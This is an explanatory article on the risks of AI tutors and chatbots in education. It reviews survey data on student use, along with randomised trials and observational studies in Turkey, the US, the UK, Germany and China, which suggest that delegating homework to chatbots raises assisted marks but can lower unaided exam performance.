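# Risks of AI tutoring and education tools: learning, thinking and fairness

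## What are AI tutors and study tools, and what is feared from them?

AI tutors and study tools are computer programs that explain material to students, answer their questions, set and check exercises, or write the work itself on request. Schools chose some of these programs. Others, most notably ChatGPT, are products for the general public that students began using at home on their own initiative. Researchers study whether students who use either kind end up able to do more, or less, than they otherwise would.

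### The kinds of tool

Computer tutoring is about sixty years old. The first programs to reach classrooms showed a short block of text, asked a question and marked the reply (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016, *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*). From the 1970s, researchers built a second generation that helps pupils while they work on a problem as well as after they answer. These programs contain the rules an expert would use, keep a running estimate of what the pupil knows, and use both to choose hints. The most widely used is Cognitive Tutor, which teaches mathematics in American schools. If a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 subtracts 5 from the left side only, such a program can match the mistake to a rule and offer a hint immediately. But its designers had to write the rules in advance, so it cannot handle requests outside them, such as writing a history essay.

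A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT has no syllabus. It generates a reply to whatever the user types, so a student who types in an essay question gets an essay. The same student could ask for an explanation of photosynthesis, say that it was too hard, and get an easier one. The OECD (2026), the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, points out in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* that these tools also differ from earlier classroom technology in that many are free and students mostly use them outside schools' control.

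Guided tutors run on the same kind of language model but give hints, questions and explanations instead of finished answers. Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free online lessons, built one called Khanmigo on OpenAI's GPT-4 and restricted it from just giving students the solution. OpenAI added another, called study mode, to ChatGPT in July 2025, and its *Introducing study mode* (2025) promises "step by step guidance instead of quick answers". A student who demands the answer is reminded that working it out is a better way to learn. However, Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) noted that students can switch study mode off at any point in the conversation.

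Teachers and schools also use AI to plan lessons, draft feedback and mark work. In the OECD's 2024 teacher survey, 37% of lower secondary teachers had used it in their job. Universities also run software such as Turnitin, which checks essays for copied passages and for signs that a machine wrote them. Students worry about these detectors. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, and their most common reason for avoiding AI, given by 42%, was the risk of being accused of cheating.

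### How many students use them

The broadest figures come from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took in 2025. The OECD reports that 46% of students across OECD countries said they use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA results, reports that only 14% had never or almost never used one for any of the schoolwork purposes on the questionnaire, and that about one in five used one almost every day.

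In the UK poll, from December 2025, 94% of university students had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. 61% had asked for an explanation of a concept and 49% for a summary of an article, while 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Universities contribute to this growth, as 38% of the students said their institution supplies AI tools. The tool supplied most often is ChatGPT, according to Advance HE, a British higher-education charity.

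American surveys disagree about how many students use AI for schoolwork. McClain, Anderson and colleagues' *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 54% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots for help with schoolwork by autumn 2025, though only 10% did all or most of their schoolwork that way. The research organisation RAND found that 62% used AI for homework that December, in a sample that also included college students. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork. Differences in respondents' ages and in question wording could account for much of that spread, so the three figures are not good evidence of a trend. RAND's series is better evidence of growth because it repeats the same question. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) reports that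 use in that series rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025.

These totals don't distinguish between delegation, where the AI produces the work, and learning support, where the student does the work and uses the AI to explain, question or check. Many students do both. Of the AI users Common Sense Media surveyed, 63% said they get answers to their schoolwork from AI, and 66% said it helps them understand the work and not just finish it faster.

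### With the AI and without it

A fourteen-year-old learning simultaneous equations might do her own homework in September and get about six out of ten. In October she starts photographing the worksheet and copying a chatbot's solutions, and her marks go up to nine or ten. In the January exam, without her phone, she gets four.

Her assisted performance (how well she does while the AI is available) has improved, but her unaided performance (how well she does afterwards without it) has not. Her teacher had every reason to think the topic was going well, because the homework marks that would once have given an early warning now reflected the chatbot's work. The OECD's *Outlook* describes several studies in which students with a general-purpose chatbot turn in better work than their peers, but the advantage disappears, or sometimes reverses, in an exam without it. A classmate who asked the same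 chatbot why a step works, then closed the laptop and solved the next five problems alone, might well have done better on both measures.

One can object that the exam is artificial, since adults will have AI at work, and 68% of the UK undergraduates agreed that understanding and using it well is essential to thrive. This objection has some force for tasks that a person will always hand over to AI, but much less for beginners, who need this topic to follow the next one and can't tell a correct solution from a plausible wrong one without some grasp of the method. The OECD therefore recommends that students learn first without generative AI, then with educational versions of it, and then with general-purpose ones.

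What the girl did is called cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an outside aid. Using a shopping list or a calculator is also offloading. It is harmless, and often sensible, when the task is not what one is trying to learn. A student loses very little by letting software format a bibliography, but one who lets it work out the essay's argument has skipped the part the teacher assigned the essay for.

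Students cannot reliably tell which has happened. In a Stanford University review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues conclude that students often report better learning experiences with AI even when their results are no better. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which researchers gave medical students virtual patients to diagnose under four teaching arrangements. Those who had AI support but no feedback from a lecturer scored lowest and felt most confident.

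### How researchers measure the effect

Tests differ in length and scale, so researchers usually convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. On a test with an average of 60 and an SD of 10, roughly two-thirds of students score between 50 and 70, and an effect of 0.2 SD equals two marks. By Kulik and Fletcher's conversions, a gain of 0.3 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile, the middle of the class, to the 62nd, and a gain of 1 SD would move the same student to the 84th.

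Measuring a change is easier than finding its cause. The girl's poor exam result does not by itself show what caused it, because the exam may have been hard or she may have struggled with the topic anyway. Comparing users with non-users has a similar weakness. In PISA, students who use AI for tasks such as summarising score lower in science, but this may partly reflect which students choose to use it.

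A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that the groups start out alike on average and later differences can be attributed to the condition. One of the largest in education tested Cognitive Tutor's algebra course. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US education department, funded the trial, and the researchers randomly assigned whole schools to take up the course or carry on as before. Education Week (2013) reported that the trial covered over 17,000 students in 147 schools and cost six million dollars. The researchers found no significant effect in the first year. In the second, students on the program gained 8 percentile points, or about 0.2 SD, which a one-year trial would have missed.

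Researchers can't randomly assign a country to have had no ChatGPT, so for questions about ordinary life they often use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose that average exam marks rise from 60 to 63 in a school where pupils take up chatbots, and from 58 to 65 in a similar school where they don't. The first school improved by 3 marks and the second by 7, so the estimated effect of the chatbots is minus 4 marks, even though marks rose in both schools. The estimate depends on the assumption that marks would have changed by the same amount in both schools without chatbots.

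Few studies meet this standard. Walker and colleagues examined 868 papers on AI in education added to their collection since their previous review and accepted 32 as strong causal evidence, bringing the total to 52. Most of those 32 studies took place outside primary and secondary schools. None of the 52 settles whether learning gains from AI last over longer periods.

### The fears, and the hope against them

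The most direct fear is that students never learn the skills AI helps them with. Learning to solve an equation or build a paragraph takes effort and some failed attempts. The OECD (2026) warns that when AI removes this "productive struggle", students may finish faster and get better immediate results but understand less deeply. An accountant who relies on software may get worse at a skill they already have, while a twelve-year-old who does so may never learn it.

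A second fear is that people who get used to ready answers lose the habit of questioning claims or working through problems in any subject. The share of American middle school pupils who worry that using AI for schoolwork harms their critical thinking rose from 48% in February 2025 to 68% that December, in RAND surveys that Education Week (2026) reported. "I'm not using my brain at all," one UK undergraduate wrote. These worries aren't evidence that AI has harmed students' thinking, and critical thinking is much harder to measure than skill at algebra.

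The third fear is that the effects will be unequal. The same chatbot may help a student who already knows enough to question it and harm one who doesn't. Guidance is also uneven. In PISA, students from better-off families were more likely to report lessons in which they had to judge the quality of AI-generated information. Software that marks essays or looks for cheating may make more mistakes about some groups of students than others. Privacy and emotional attachment are further concerns. Of the UK undergraduates, 18% gave weak protection of their data as a reason to use AI less, and 15% had used AI for friendship, company, advice or relief from loneliness.

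But people have long hoped that a machine could give every pupil the individual tutor that only some families can pay for. IDA, a US defence research institute with an interest in training soldiers, says that one-to-one teaching works substantially better than classroom instruction but is unaffordable except in rare instances, and that computers might make it practicable. A chatbot is also available at any hour and doesn't get impatient. One UK student valued being able to ask "as many times as I want without being turned away".

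Advocates of AI tutors often cite the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who claimed in 1984 that human tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations (SD), enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. That number is too high. Kulik and Fletcher traced it to two studies by Bloom's graduate students, in which the tutored pupils also followed a programme that required them to master each unit before moving on. The programme alone raised achievement by 1.2 SD, and the tutors added 0.8. The median effect across five broader reviews of human tutoring was 0.4 SD. That would still move an average pupil to about the 66th percentile, and a tool that delivered even half that gain at almost no cost, to pupils who now get no tutoring, would be worth having. Older computer tutors suggest that this is possible. Kulik and Fletcher found a median gain of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations, although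 other reviewers found an average effect near zero for Cognitive Tutor's algebra course in high schools.

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, made the best-known promise about AI tutoring in a 2023 talk, when he said it could give every student on the planet an "amazing personal tutor". Three years later, in Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he conceded that Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, had been "a non-event" for many students because they hardly used it. A geometry teacher in Indiana who tried it found that pupils disliked a program that made mistakes and still wouldn't give them the answer, and saw more of them using AI just to find answers. Students readily use chatbots that do give answers, so their low use of Khanmigo counts against Khan's hope. A tutor that waits for questions helps pupils who know what to ask,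 and they may not be the ones who most need a tutor.

In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan denies that any of this means AI tutoring has failed. Khan Academy has since moved Khanmigo inside its practice problems, where it prompts pupils to explain how they got an answer even when they haven't asked for help. Khan also argues that banning AI in schools would hurt poorer students most, because wealthier families will keep paying for tutors.

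## Do students learn less when they study with a chatbot?

Sometimes they do. In several randomised trials, some students studied with a general-purpose chatbot and others studied without one, and then everyone took a test without it. The chatbot users learned less in one large trial and more in another, and in others the researchers could not detect a difference. Differences in what the students had to do, and in what they would have done without the chatbot, can explain much of this disagreement.

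### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known evidence that students can learn less with a chatbot comes from a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024) gave nearly a thousand pupils maths problems to practise on, and then an exam. Pupils who practised with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils who had only their books and notes, but 17% lower in the exam, which they sat without the chatbot. Pupils who practised with a guided version of the chatbot scored 127% higher on the practice problems than those with only books and notes, and about the same in the exam.

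The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes the experiment, which ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classes of the ninth, tenth and eleventh grades. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved an example or two on the board. The pupils worked through practice problems, then sat an exam without books or laptops. Teachers had paired each exam problem with a practice problem that used the same ideas, so a pupil who had really worked through the practice was well prepared. Marks on both the practice and the exam counted towards final grades.

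The researchers assigned every pupil in a class to the same condition. The school places pupils in its ordinary classes at random, so this still works as random assignment of pupils. It fills its honours classes differently, so the main analysis leaves them out and covers 839 pupils.

The two chatbots looked the same on screen and differed only in their prompts, the hidden instructions GPT-4 received before the pupil typed anything. For the plain version, the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem, asked it to tutor the pupil through it, and added "Please follow the student's instructions carefully," so a pupil who asked for the answer usually got it. For the guided version, teachers wrote the correct solution to every problem and listed the mistakes pupils tend to make. The researchers then told GPT-4 to ask for the pupil's own work first, to start with as little help as possible, and never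 to give the full solution.

The differences look smaller in marks than in percentages because pupils without AI averaged only 28 out of 100 on the practice problems and 32 on the exam. Practice marks averaged about 42 with the plain chatbot and about 64 with the guided version. On the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot averaged about 27, five marks (0.19 SD) lower than those without AI. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the true loss could be between one mark and ten. Pupils who had used the guided version scored within half a mark of those without AI on the exam, so they had learned about as much, even though their practice marks were more than twice as high.

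The plain version of the GPT-4 chatbot was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues gave it all 57 practice problems ten times each, using the question pupils most often typed ("What is the answer?"). To check whether it had taught pupils wrong methods, the researchers looked at the problems on which it reasoned badly most often. Pupils with the plain chatbot lost practice marks on those problems, but the researchers found no sign of a further loss on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic slips lowered practice marks about as much as faulty reasoning did, though a teenager following the working should have caught them. Pupils therefore seem to have been copying answers. If so, current models, which would get nearly all of these problems right, would raise practice marks further but leave pupils just as unprepared for the exam.

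The trial also has limits. Pupils took the exam at the end of the same session, so it measured what they could do straight after practising, not what they remembered later. Unlike the plain version, the guided one gave GPT-4 the correct solutions and instructed it to withhold them, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

### A gain in a computer lab

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a small American college where more than 80% of students already used AI. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic most of them knew little about (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly assigned students to two computer labs and randomly chose which lab could use AI. Students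 in the AI lab had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open in their browser, while those in the other lab could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Everyone got the same short introductory reading.

All the students then answered five multiple-choice questions with no outside help. About a week later they came back for ten more questions and a second essay, again without help. The researchers had not told them to expect a second test, and no student reported studying for it.

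On the first test, students without AI got 56% of the questions right, and students with access to it scored 7 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later the gap was 4 points (0.21 SD). These figures are the effect of being allowed to use AI, and about a third of the students allowed to use it never opened the account. For students who used ChatGPT because they were allowed to, Contractor and Reyes estimate gains of 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD a week later. On the second essay, which students wrote unaided, graders who did not know which lab a student had sat in rated the AI group 0.24 SD higher.

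There is as much reason to doubt these gains as the Turkish loss. Seven percentage points on a five-question test is about a third of a question, and some of that may be due to cheating. Students from the AI lab were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit that they had used forbidden help on the first test. When the researchers excluded everyone who admitted it, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, although excluding the students whom supervisors had caught reduced it only to 0.24. In the second session, nobody admitted cheating and supervisors caught nobody, so cheating is less likely to explain that result, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker. If the chatbot made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 7 of every 100 such experiments, and researchers usually want fewer than 5.

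The results also changed between drafts. Contractor and Reyes reported a gain after a week of 5.1 points in the July 2026 version and 3.9 points in the October version. The essays that students wrote with AI were barely better than the others in the July version, but 0.34 standard deviations better in the October version. Both versions describe the same 211 students, so the differences must come from choices about how to analyse the data. A modest gain still looks more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

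### Trials that could not find a difference

A third trial, with more students than Contractor and Reyes's, found no clear effect. Franco and colleagues (2026), whose work Contractor and Reyes summarise, taught Esperanto to 572 students at the University of Nottingham. After a 15-minute lesson, the students had about 20 minutes for practice questions, using an ordinary web browser, ChatGPT, or ChatGPT with brief written advice on how to learn with it. They then took a 15-question exam without help, with a financial incentive to do well. Students with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 0.04 SD higher than the browser group, a difference of less than a tenth of a question. Those who also got the advice scored 0.12 SD lower than the browser group. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

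*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two experiments at a German university in which students, most of them complete beginners, spent 45 minutes learning to program in Python. Some could use GPT-3.5 during the exercises. All students took a 20-question test beforehand and a similar one afterwards, without the chatbot. In the first experiment, with 107 students, those who had the chatbot answered an average of 5.4 more questions correctly on the second test, and those without it 4.8 more. In the second, with 69 students, the gains were 5.0 and 4.2, and in both experiments chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

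This does not show that chatbots make no difference to beginners. The first experiment is compatible with anything from a loss of one question to a gain of nearly two, or roughly −0.2 to +0.4 SD. That range includes both the Turkish result and the one from Middlebury.

Contractor and Reyes compare their gain with those in 14 other randomised experiments, which average 0.19 SD. This is weaker support than it seems. The average includes several guided tutors, so it doesn't describe ChatGPT as students normally find it. It also includes the two German experiments at 0.25 and 0.42 SD. Those figures match the raw gaps in final scores, but the students with the chatbot had already scored higher on a pretest. When Lehmann and colleagues adjust for that head start and other differences between the groups, the gains fall to roughly 0.1 and 0.2 SD.

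The same comparison contains several smaller trials of ordinary chatbots. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave programming students at TU Munich a 90-minute exercise. Those with ChatGPT did better on the exercise but learned no more than those without AI (−0.01 SD). Ba and colleagues (2024) found no difference among 77 medical interns, though nearly everyone scored close to full marks, which would have hidden any difference. Three other trials with medical and dental students, by Gan and colleagues (2024), Kavadella and colleagues (2024) and Huang and colleagues (2025), found large gains of between 0.40 and 0.67 SD. In the trial by Huang and colleagues, dental students trained for a week with instructional videos, either alone or with ChatGPT, and then performed a procedure in virtual reality, which ChatGPT could explain but not practise for them.

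Lehmann and colleagues did find a loss in real coursework. They studied 113 graduate students who took two programming courses with weekly homework at a Dutch university in spring 2023. Nobody recorded who used ChatGPT, so the researchers had it answer each homework question 50 times and measured how closely each student's code resembled the most similar answer. Students who copy may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used ChatGPT outages, which students could not control, to isolate the effect of copying. Students working during an outage could not copy from ChatGPT, and their code resembled its answers less. Using this method, the researchers estimate that handing in an answer identical to ChatGPT's lowers a student's mark on every later question by 6 points out of 100.

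The direction of that estimate is more believable than its size. It implies that copying ten answers would lower a student's mark on each later question by 60 points, which can't be right in courses where the average homework mark was 95. The later marks were also for homework, which students did when they could still use ChatGPT. The estimate is evidence that copying does harm over several weeks, but it doesn't measure how well students perform without help.

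### Why the results differ

In the Middlebury lab, students with and without AI both spent about 33 of their 35 minutes on the task, since they had little else to do. At home, a student who finishes an essay in ten minutes is more likely to stop studying, and Contractor and Reyes say their results do not imply that learning will rise as AI spreads. They measured how much students learn from a fixed amount of study, but AI can also change how much students study at home. This is a good reason to expect less from chatbots at home than in a lab. It doesn't explain the loss in Turkey, where pupils also worked in a timed lesson.

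A better explanation for the result in Turkey is that the chatbot could do the task the pupils were meant to learn. They practised by solving the kind of problem that was on the exam, so anyone who copied the answers got no practice. At Middlebury the chatbot could write the essay, but the tests covered facts and mechanisms that a student can learn by reading or asking questions. Students who had it write the essay therefore missed less of what the tests measured. The dental students were at the opposite extreme from the pupils in Turkey, because a chatbot could not do the drilling for them.

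Students also used chatbots differently when they had a choice. Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot mostly asked for answers. At Middlebury, 56% of the students with access asked for an explanation, and 29% asked for a draft. These students were volunteers at a selective college who earned lottery tickets for correct answers and worked with supervisors in the room, so they may have used the chatbot more responsibly than they do at home. But incentives can't fully explain the difference, because the Turkish exam counted towards grades. The Turkish pupils may not have seen that asking for answers could harm their learning, as those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned any less.

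Small conveniences also affect how students use a chatbot. In Lehmann and colleagues' first experiment, the lab's software accidentally blocked copying and pasting. Three weeks later, with copying and pasting restored, students sent more messages, and the share asking for a solution rose from 42% to 64%.

The results may also depend on how the students without AI studied. The Turkish pupils without AI used their notes and textbook to work through problems closely matched to the exam, a method that is hard to improve on. The Middlebury students without AI spent more than half of their time drafting, editing and taking notes, which is a slow way to learn facts for a multiple-choice test. Students with AI there moved about 5% of their time from writing to reading and searching. In Nottingham, the browser group attempted more practice questions than either ChatGPT group, so the lost practice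 may have cancelled out any benefit from ChatGPT's explanations.

These explanations were all made after the results were known. The trials also differ in age group, subject, country and chatbot, and nobody has rerun the Turkish experiment with an essay or the Middlebury one at home.

### A tutoring gain and a delegation loss

Contractor and Reyes offer a simple model in which the same chatbot can increase or reduce how much students learn. In the model, students learn from both reading and writing. AI helps them learn more from reading, because they can ask about whatever is unclear, but it can also write the essay for them.

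Suppose a student reads for 30 minutes and writes an essay for 30, and each minute adds one unit of knowledge. Without AI, she gains 60 units. Now suppose a chatbot helps her learn 20% more from each minute of reading. If she uses it for the reading and still writes the essay herself, she gains 36 units from reading and 30 from writing, or 66 in total. If she has the chatbot write the essay, she gains 72 units if she spends the freed half-hour reading and 36 if she spends it on her phone.

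The full model replaces minutes with effort and lets the student choose how much to make. Knowledge is reading effort times its return plus writing effort times its return. The quality of the essay is writing effort plus a share of the student's knowledge, because people write better about what they understand. The student values both knowledge and a good essay, and each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the one before. The effect of AI on knowledge then comes to:

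gain from tutoring − learning displaced by delegation − tutoring gain lost by delegating

A student who writes her own essay gets the full benefit of a chatbot's tutoring. If she has the chatbot write it, she misses what writing it would have taught her. She also has one less reason to read, because what she learns won't improve the essay, so she benefits less from the tutoring too.

Because of this second loss, delegation leads to worse results in the full model than in the half-hour example. When Contractor and Reyes set every constant in the model to one as an illustration, a student without AI acquires 5 units of knowledge. If AI raises the return on reading by 20%, she gets 5.9 units when she writes the essay herself and 2.4 when she delegates it. The chatbot would have to double the return on reading for her to break even by delegating. The favorable case above, in which all the freed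 time goes into reading, never arises in the full model, because a student always puts less effort into reading when she delegates than when she writes. The few Middlebury students who only delegated behaved roughly like this. They spent about a third less time on reading and searching than those who used ChatGPT only for learning support, and finished sooner.

In the model, a student delegates her essay to the AI if its essay is good enough, or her time is valuable enough, to outweigh the knowledge she gives up. She may delegate even when she would have written a better essay herself, because it saves her effort. Students who care more about learning delegate less. Better explanations from a chatbot make it more worthwhile for students to write their own essays, but better AI essays make it more tempting to delegate.

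Contractor and Reyes built the model to explain results they already had, so its fit to those results is no evidence for it. The model also assumes that a chatbot's explanations help. But it makes the testable prediction that students who delegate work to the chatbot will hand in better essays but show no improvement once they can't use it.

### Students who asked and students who delegated

To check this, a research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and grouped the users by how they had used it. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and all the students who had no AI.

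| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Essay written with AI | Test the same day | Test a week later | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning support only | 46 | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Delegation only | 7 | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The bottom row is what the model predicts. Students who only delegated work to ChatGPT handed in by far the best essays but had lost their whole advantage a week later. Those who used it only to explain and check things submitted ordinary essays and kept most of their lead on the test.

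But that row has only seven students, and the margin of error on their later test score runs from about one standard deviation below the students without AI to half a standard deviation above them. Who belongs in the row is also debatable. When Contractor and Reyes had an AI model label the same conversations, it put 18 students there. They classed 32% of users as delegators in the July version of their paper, but 9% in the October version.

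The main problem is that students were randomly given access to the chatbot but chose how to use it, and including more students would not fix that. The delegators may have been less interested in the topic or in a hurry, and might have remembered less a week later whatever tools they had. They already differed from the others at the start: five of the seven were men, against about a quarter of the learning-support group, and they got 43% of the questions right before the session, against 27%. The middle row also doesn't fit a simple link between delegating and remembering less. Students who delegated some of the work and also asked for explanations did best on the first test, and a week later they were still about level with those who had never delegated.

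A stronger test is to assign students at random to different ways of using the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did something like this, such as by changing the chatbot's instructions or requiring students to take notes. In four of them, students steered towards learning support scored higher on later tests. One of the four is the Turkish trial, where pupils with the guided version outscored those with the plain one by 0.18 SD. In one of the other two, students in Nottingham who received written advice pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT but did no better in the exam.

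## What has happened in ordinary schools since chatbots arrived?

Homework has become quicker to do and a less reliable measure of what pupils know. In one Chinese county, pupils who took up chatbots got better homework marks and much worse exam marks. On an American maths platform, students now spend less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot, and seem to do somewhat worse on such problems under supervision. In PISA, 15-year-olds who never use AI to draft or summarise texts score higher in science than those who do. None of this evidence comes from randomised trials, so factors other than AI could explain some or all of these results.

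### Better homework and worse exams in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, roughly ages 12 to 18, for up to 30 months. They make up about 90% of the secondary school pupils in a fairly poor county of more than a million people in central China. The local education bureau supplied their marks for weekly homework and for monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects. Pupils collect and hand in homework on a digital platform that records both times, so the researchers could also estimate how long each assignment took.

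In June 2025 the bureau asked the pupils whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80% used it, up from almost none in 2022. Most used general-purpose chatbots made in China, such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

Because pupils started in different months, the researchers could use a staggered version of difference-in-differences. For a pupil who first used a chatbot in October 2024, they compare her marks in September, the last month before she started, with her marks in a later month, such as March 2025. They calculate the same change for pupils who had still not used AI by June 2025. If her average went from 100 to 82 while theirs went from 100 to 102, the estimated effect is minus 20. The researchers repeat this for every starting month and every later month, then average the results by how long pupils had been using AI. They use only pupils who had not started by June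 2025 as the comparison group because simpler versions of the method also compare late starters with early ones, which gives misleading estimates if the early starters' marks are still falling.

Six to ten months after pupils took up AI, their homework marks were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, but their monthly exam marks were 20% lower. An assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64. The exam loss grew for about six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues think that pupils needed time to learn how to do their homework with these tools, and that gaps in their knowledge built up meanwhile.

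The researchers also looked at two entrance exams: the Zhongkao, which decides which high school a pupil can attend, and the Gaokao, which alone decides college admission. The headline losses of 24% and 18% apply only to pupils who had used AI for at least two years. Across all users, the average loss was about 7% in each exam. A smaller loss makes sense because these exams cover several years of material, and most users had learned much of it before they had a chatbot. The evidence is weaker than for the monthly exams because pupils sit each entrance exam only once. The researchers therefore had to use an ordinary monthly exam as the baseline, and they could not check whether the scores of users and non-users had followed similar trends before the users started using AI.

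### Which users lost marks

Most of the drop in monthly exam marks was among pupils whose homework times suggest that AI did the work for them. Pupils without AI rarely finished an assignment in under 50 minutes. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes and half in under 45. These fast pupils got very high homework marks, about what a chatbot would score on similar questions, but very low exam marks.

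Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long, and better on the homework itself. They had been average pupils before using AI, so prior ability doesn't explain why they avoided the loss. But they chose to spend that long, just as the Middlebury students chose whether to ask ChatGPT for explanations or for a draft. They may have had stricter parents, or known better how to learn with a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues therefore don't attribute the difference between fast and slow workers to homework time, and they doubt that simply making pupils spend longer on homework would restore what they had lost.

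*The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay about the Chinese study, quotes the Google researcher Blake Richards, who argued that pupils using AI do as well or better when compared with others who study for as long. This is roughly true of the slower workers, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless. If chatbots harm learning by letting pupils skip work, comparing pupils who did equal amounts of work leaves out that harm. Any benefit from working longer with a chatbot would also have reached few pupils. Strömberg told the essay's author that only 20 AI users had ever averaged 75 minutes on their homework, each in just one month.

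Lost homework time alone cannot explain a 20% drop in marks. These pupils save two to three hours a week, or 5 to 6% of the 42 to 44 hours they spend in class and on homework. Strömberg and colleagues point out that practising problems teaches more per hour than most other kinds of study. They also suspect that pupils who delegate their weekend homework delegate smaller weekday tasks that the platform doesn't record.

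The results by subject are harder to explain. The largest losses in marks, 27% on average, were in social sciences such as politics and geography. The losses were about 22% in maths and other sciences, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Yet pupils mostly used AI for maths and English, and only 30 to 40% of all pupils, at most half of the AI users, reported using it in any other subject. If delegating homework lowered marks only in the same subject, pupils who delegated their politics homework would have had to lose more than half their politics marks. Perhaps pupils who delegate in some subjects stop studying properly in all of them, or perhaps something other than AI also lowered their marks.

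### How far to trust so large a loss

The average loss in monthly exam scores was 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls this "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. For comparison, he cites a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria that found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations.

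The losses look large partly because they are measured against the spread of pupils' averages across seven to nine subjects. Those averages are closer together than marks in any one subject, because a pupil who is weak in maths is often stronger in something else, so the same drop looks larger. Strömberg and colleagues say their effects are about half as large on the single-subject scale that most other studies use. In maths the loss was 0.84 SD, which would still take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 20th percentile.

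They also compare their 20% loss with the 17% loss in the Turkish trial, but percentages make the two results look more alike than they are. The Turkish scores were low and widely spread, so a 17% loss was only 0.19 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the loss in Chinese maths exams. Months of delegated homework could well do more damage than four lessons with a chatbot, but the Turkish trial doesn't confirm an effect this large.

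An illness or a loss of interest in school could lead a pupil both to start using a chatbot and to do worse in exams. Demombynes agrees with Strömberg and colleagues that such shocks cannot fully explain the results, and thinks they probably played a very minor part. One example Demombynes gives is children whose parents move away for work, which is common in parts of China and often followed by falling marks. Such misfortunes also happened before chatbots spread, but when Strömberg and colleagues looked for pupils without AI whose average fell by more than 20% over about six months, they found five. Users and non-users also had nearly identical marks before the users started, and their marks had been moving in parallel.

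The pupils who never took up AI might be a poor guide to what would have happened without it, for example if teachers set easier exams as marks fell, or if classmates with free evenings distracted the pupils who were still working. The researchers found no sign of either. The loss was 23% in exams that all the county's schools took from the same paper, and non-users did no worse in classes with many AI users than in classes with few. Some supposed non-users may have hidden their AI use, because the education bureau sent the survey through their own teachers. That would put some users in the comparison group and make the estimated loss too small.

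The starting dates are a bigger weakness. Pupils reported them afterwards, in some cases more than two years later, although teachers had told them to check when they had registered their accounts. Strömberg and colleagues argue that pupils did not give dates that were too late, because their marks did not begin to fall before the reported dates. Dates that were too early would only make the fall in marks seem to take longer to begin.

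Some of the earliest dates when pupils said they started using AI are hard to believe. One group reported starting in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before Doubao's launch. The researchers estimate that the earliest users had already lost about 25% by early 2023. These pupils either gave the wrong date or used a much weaker tool, and neither explanation fits such a large early loss. The two-year entrance exam results rely on pupils like these, because anyone who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, when few pupils in the county used it. The 20% loss in monthly exams is less affected, since most users started later.

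Even if the loss was this large, schools might not have noticed it. Strömberg and colleagues argue that until mid-2024 too few pupils used AI to lower the county's average mark by more than 3.4%, though by June 2025 the average was 9.9% lower than it would have been without AI. Each teacher also sees only one subject, and even among pupils who don't use AI, it isn't very unusual for marks in one subject to fall this far.

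The loss has also shrunk. Pupils who had used AI for five months were about 25% behind in early 2023 but 16% behind in June 2025, perhaps because they or their teachers had adapted. Pupils who reported using AI for no more than an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. We would expect this pattern if AI causes the loss, but pupils who are falling behind may also turn to AI more. The study is good evidence that taking up a chatbot lowered exam marks in this county, but much weaker evidence of by how much.

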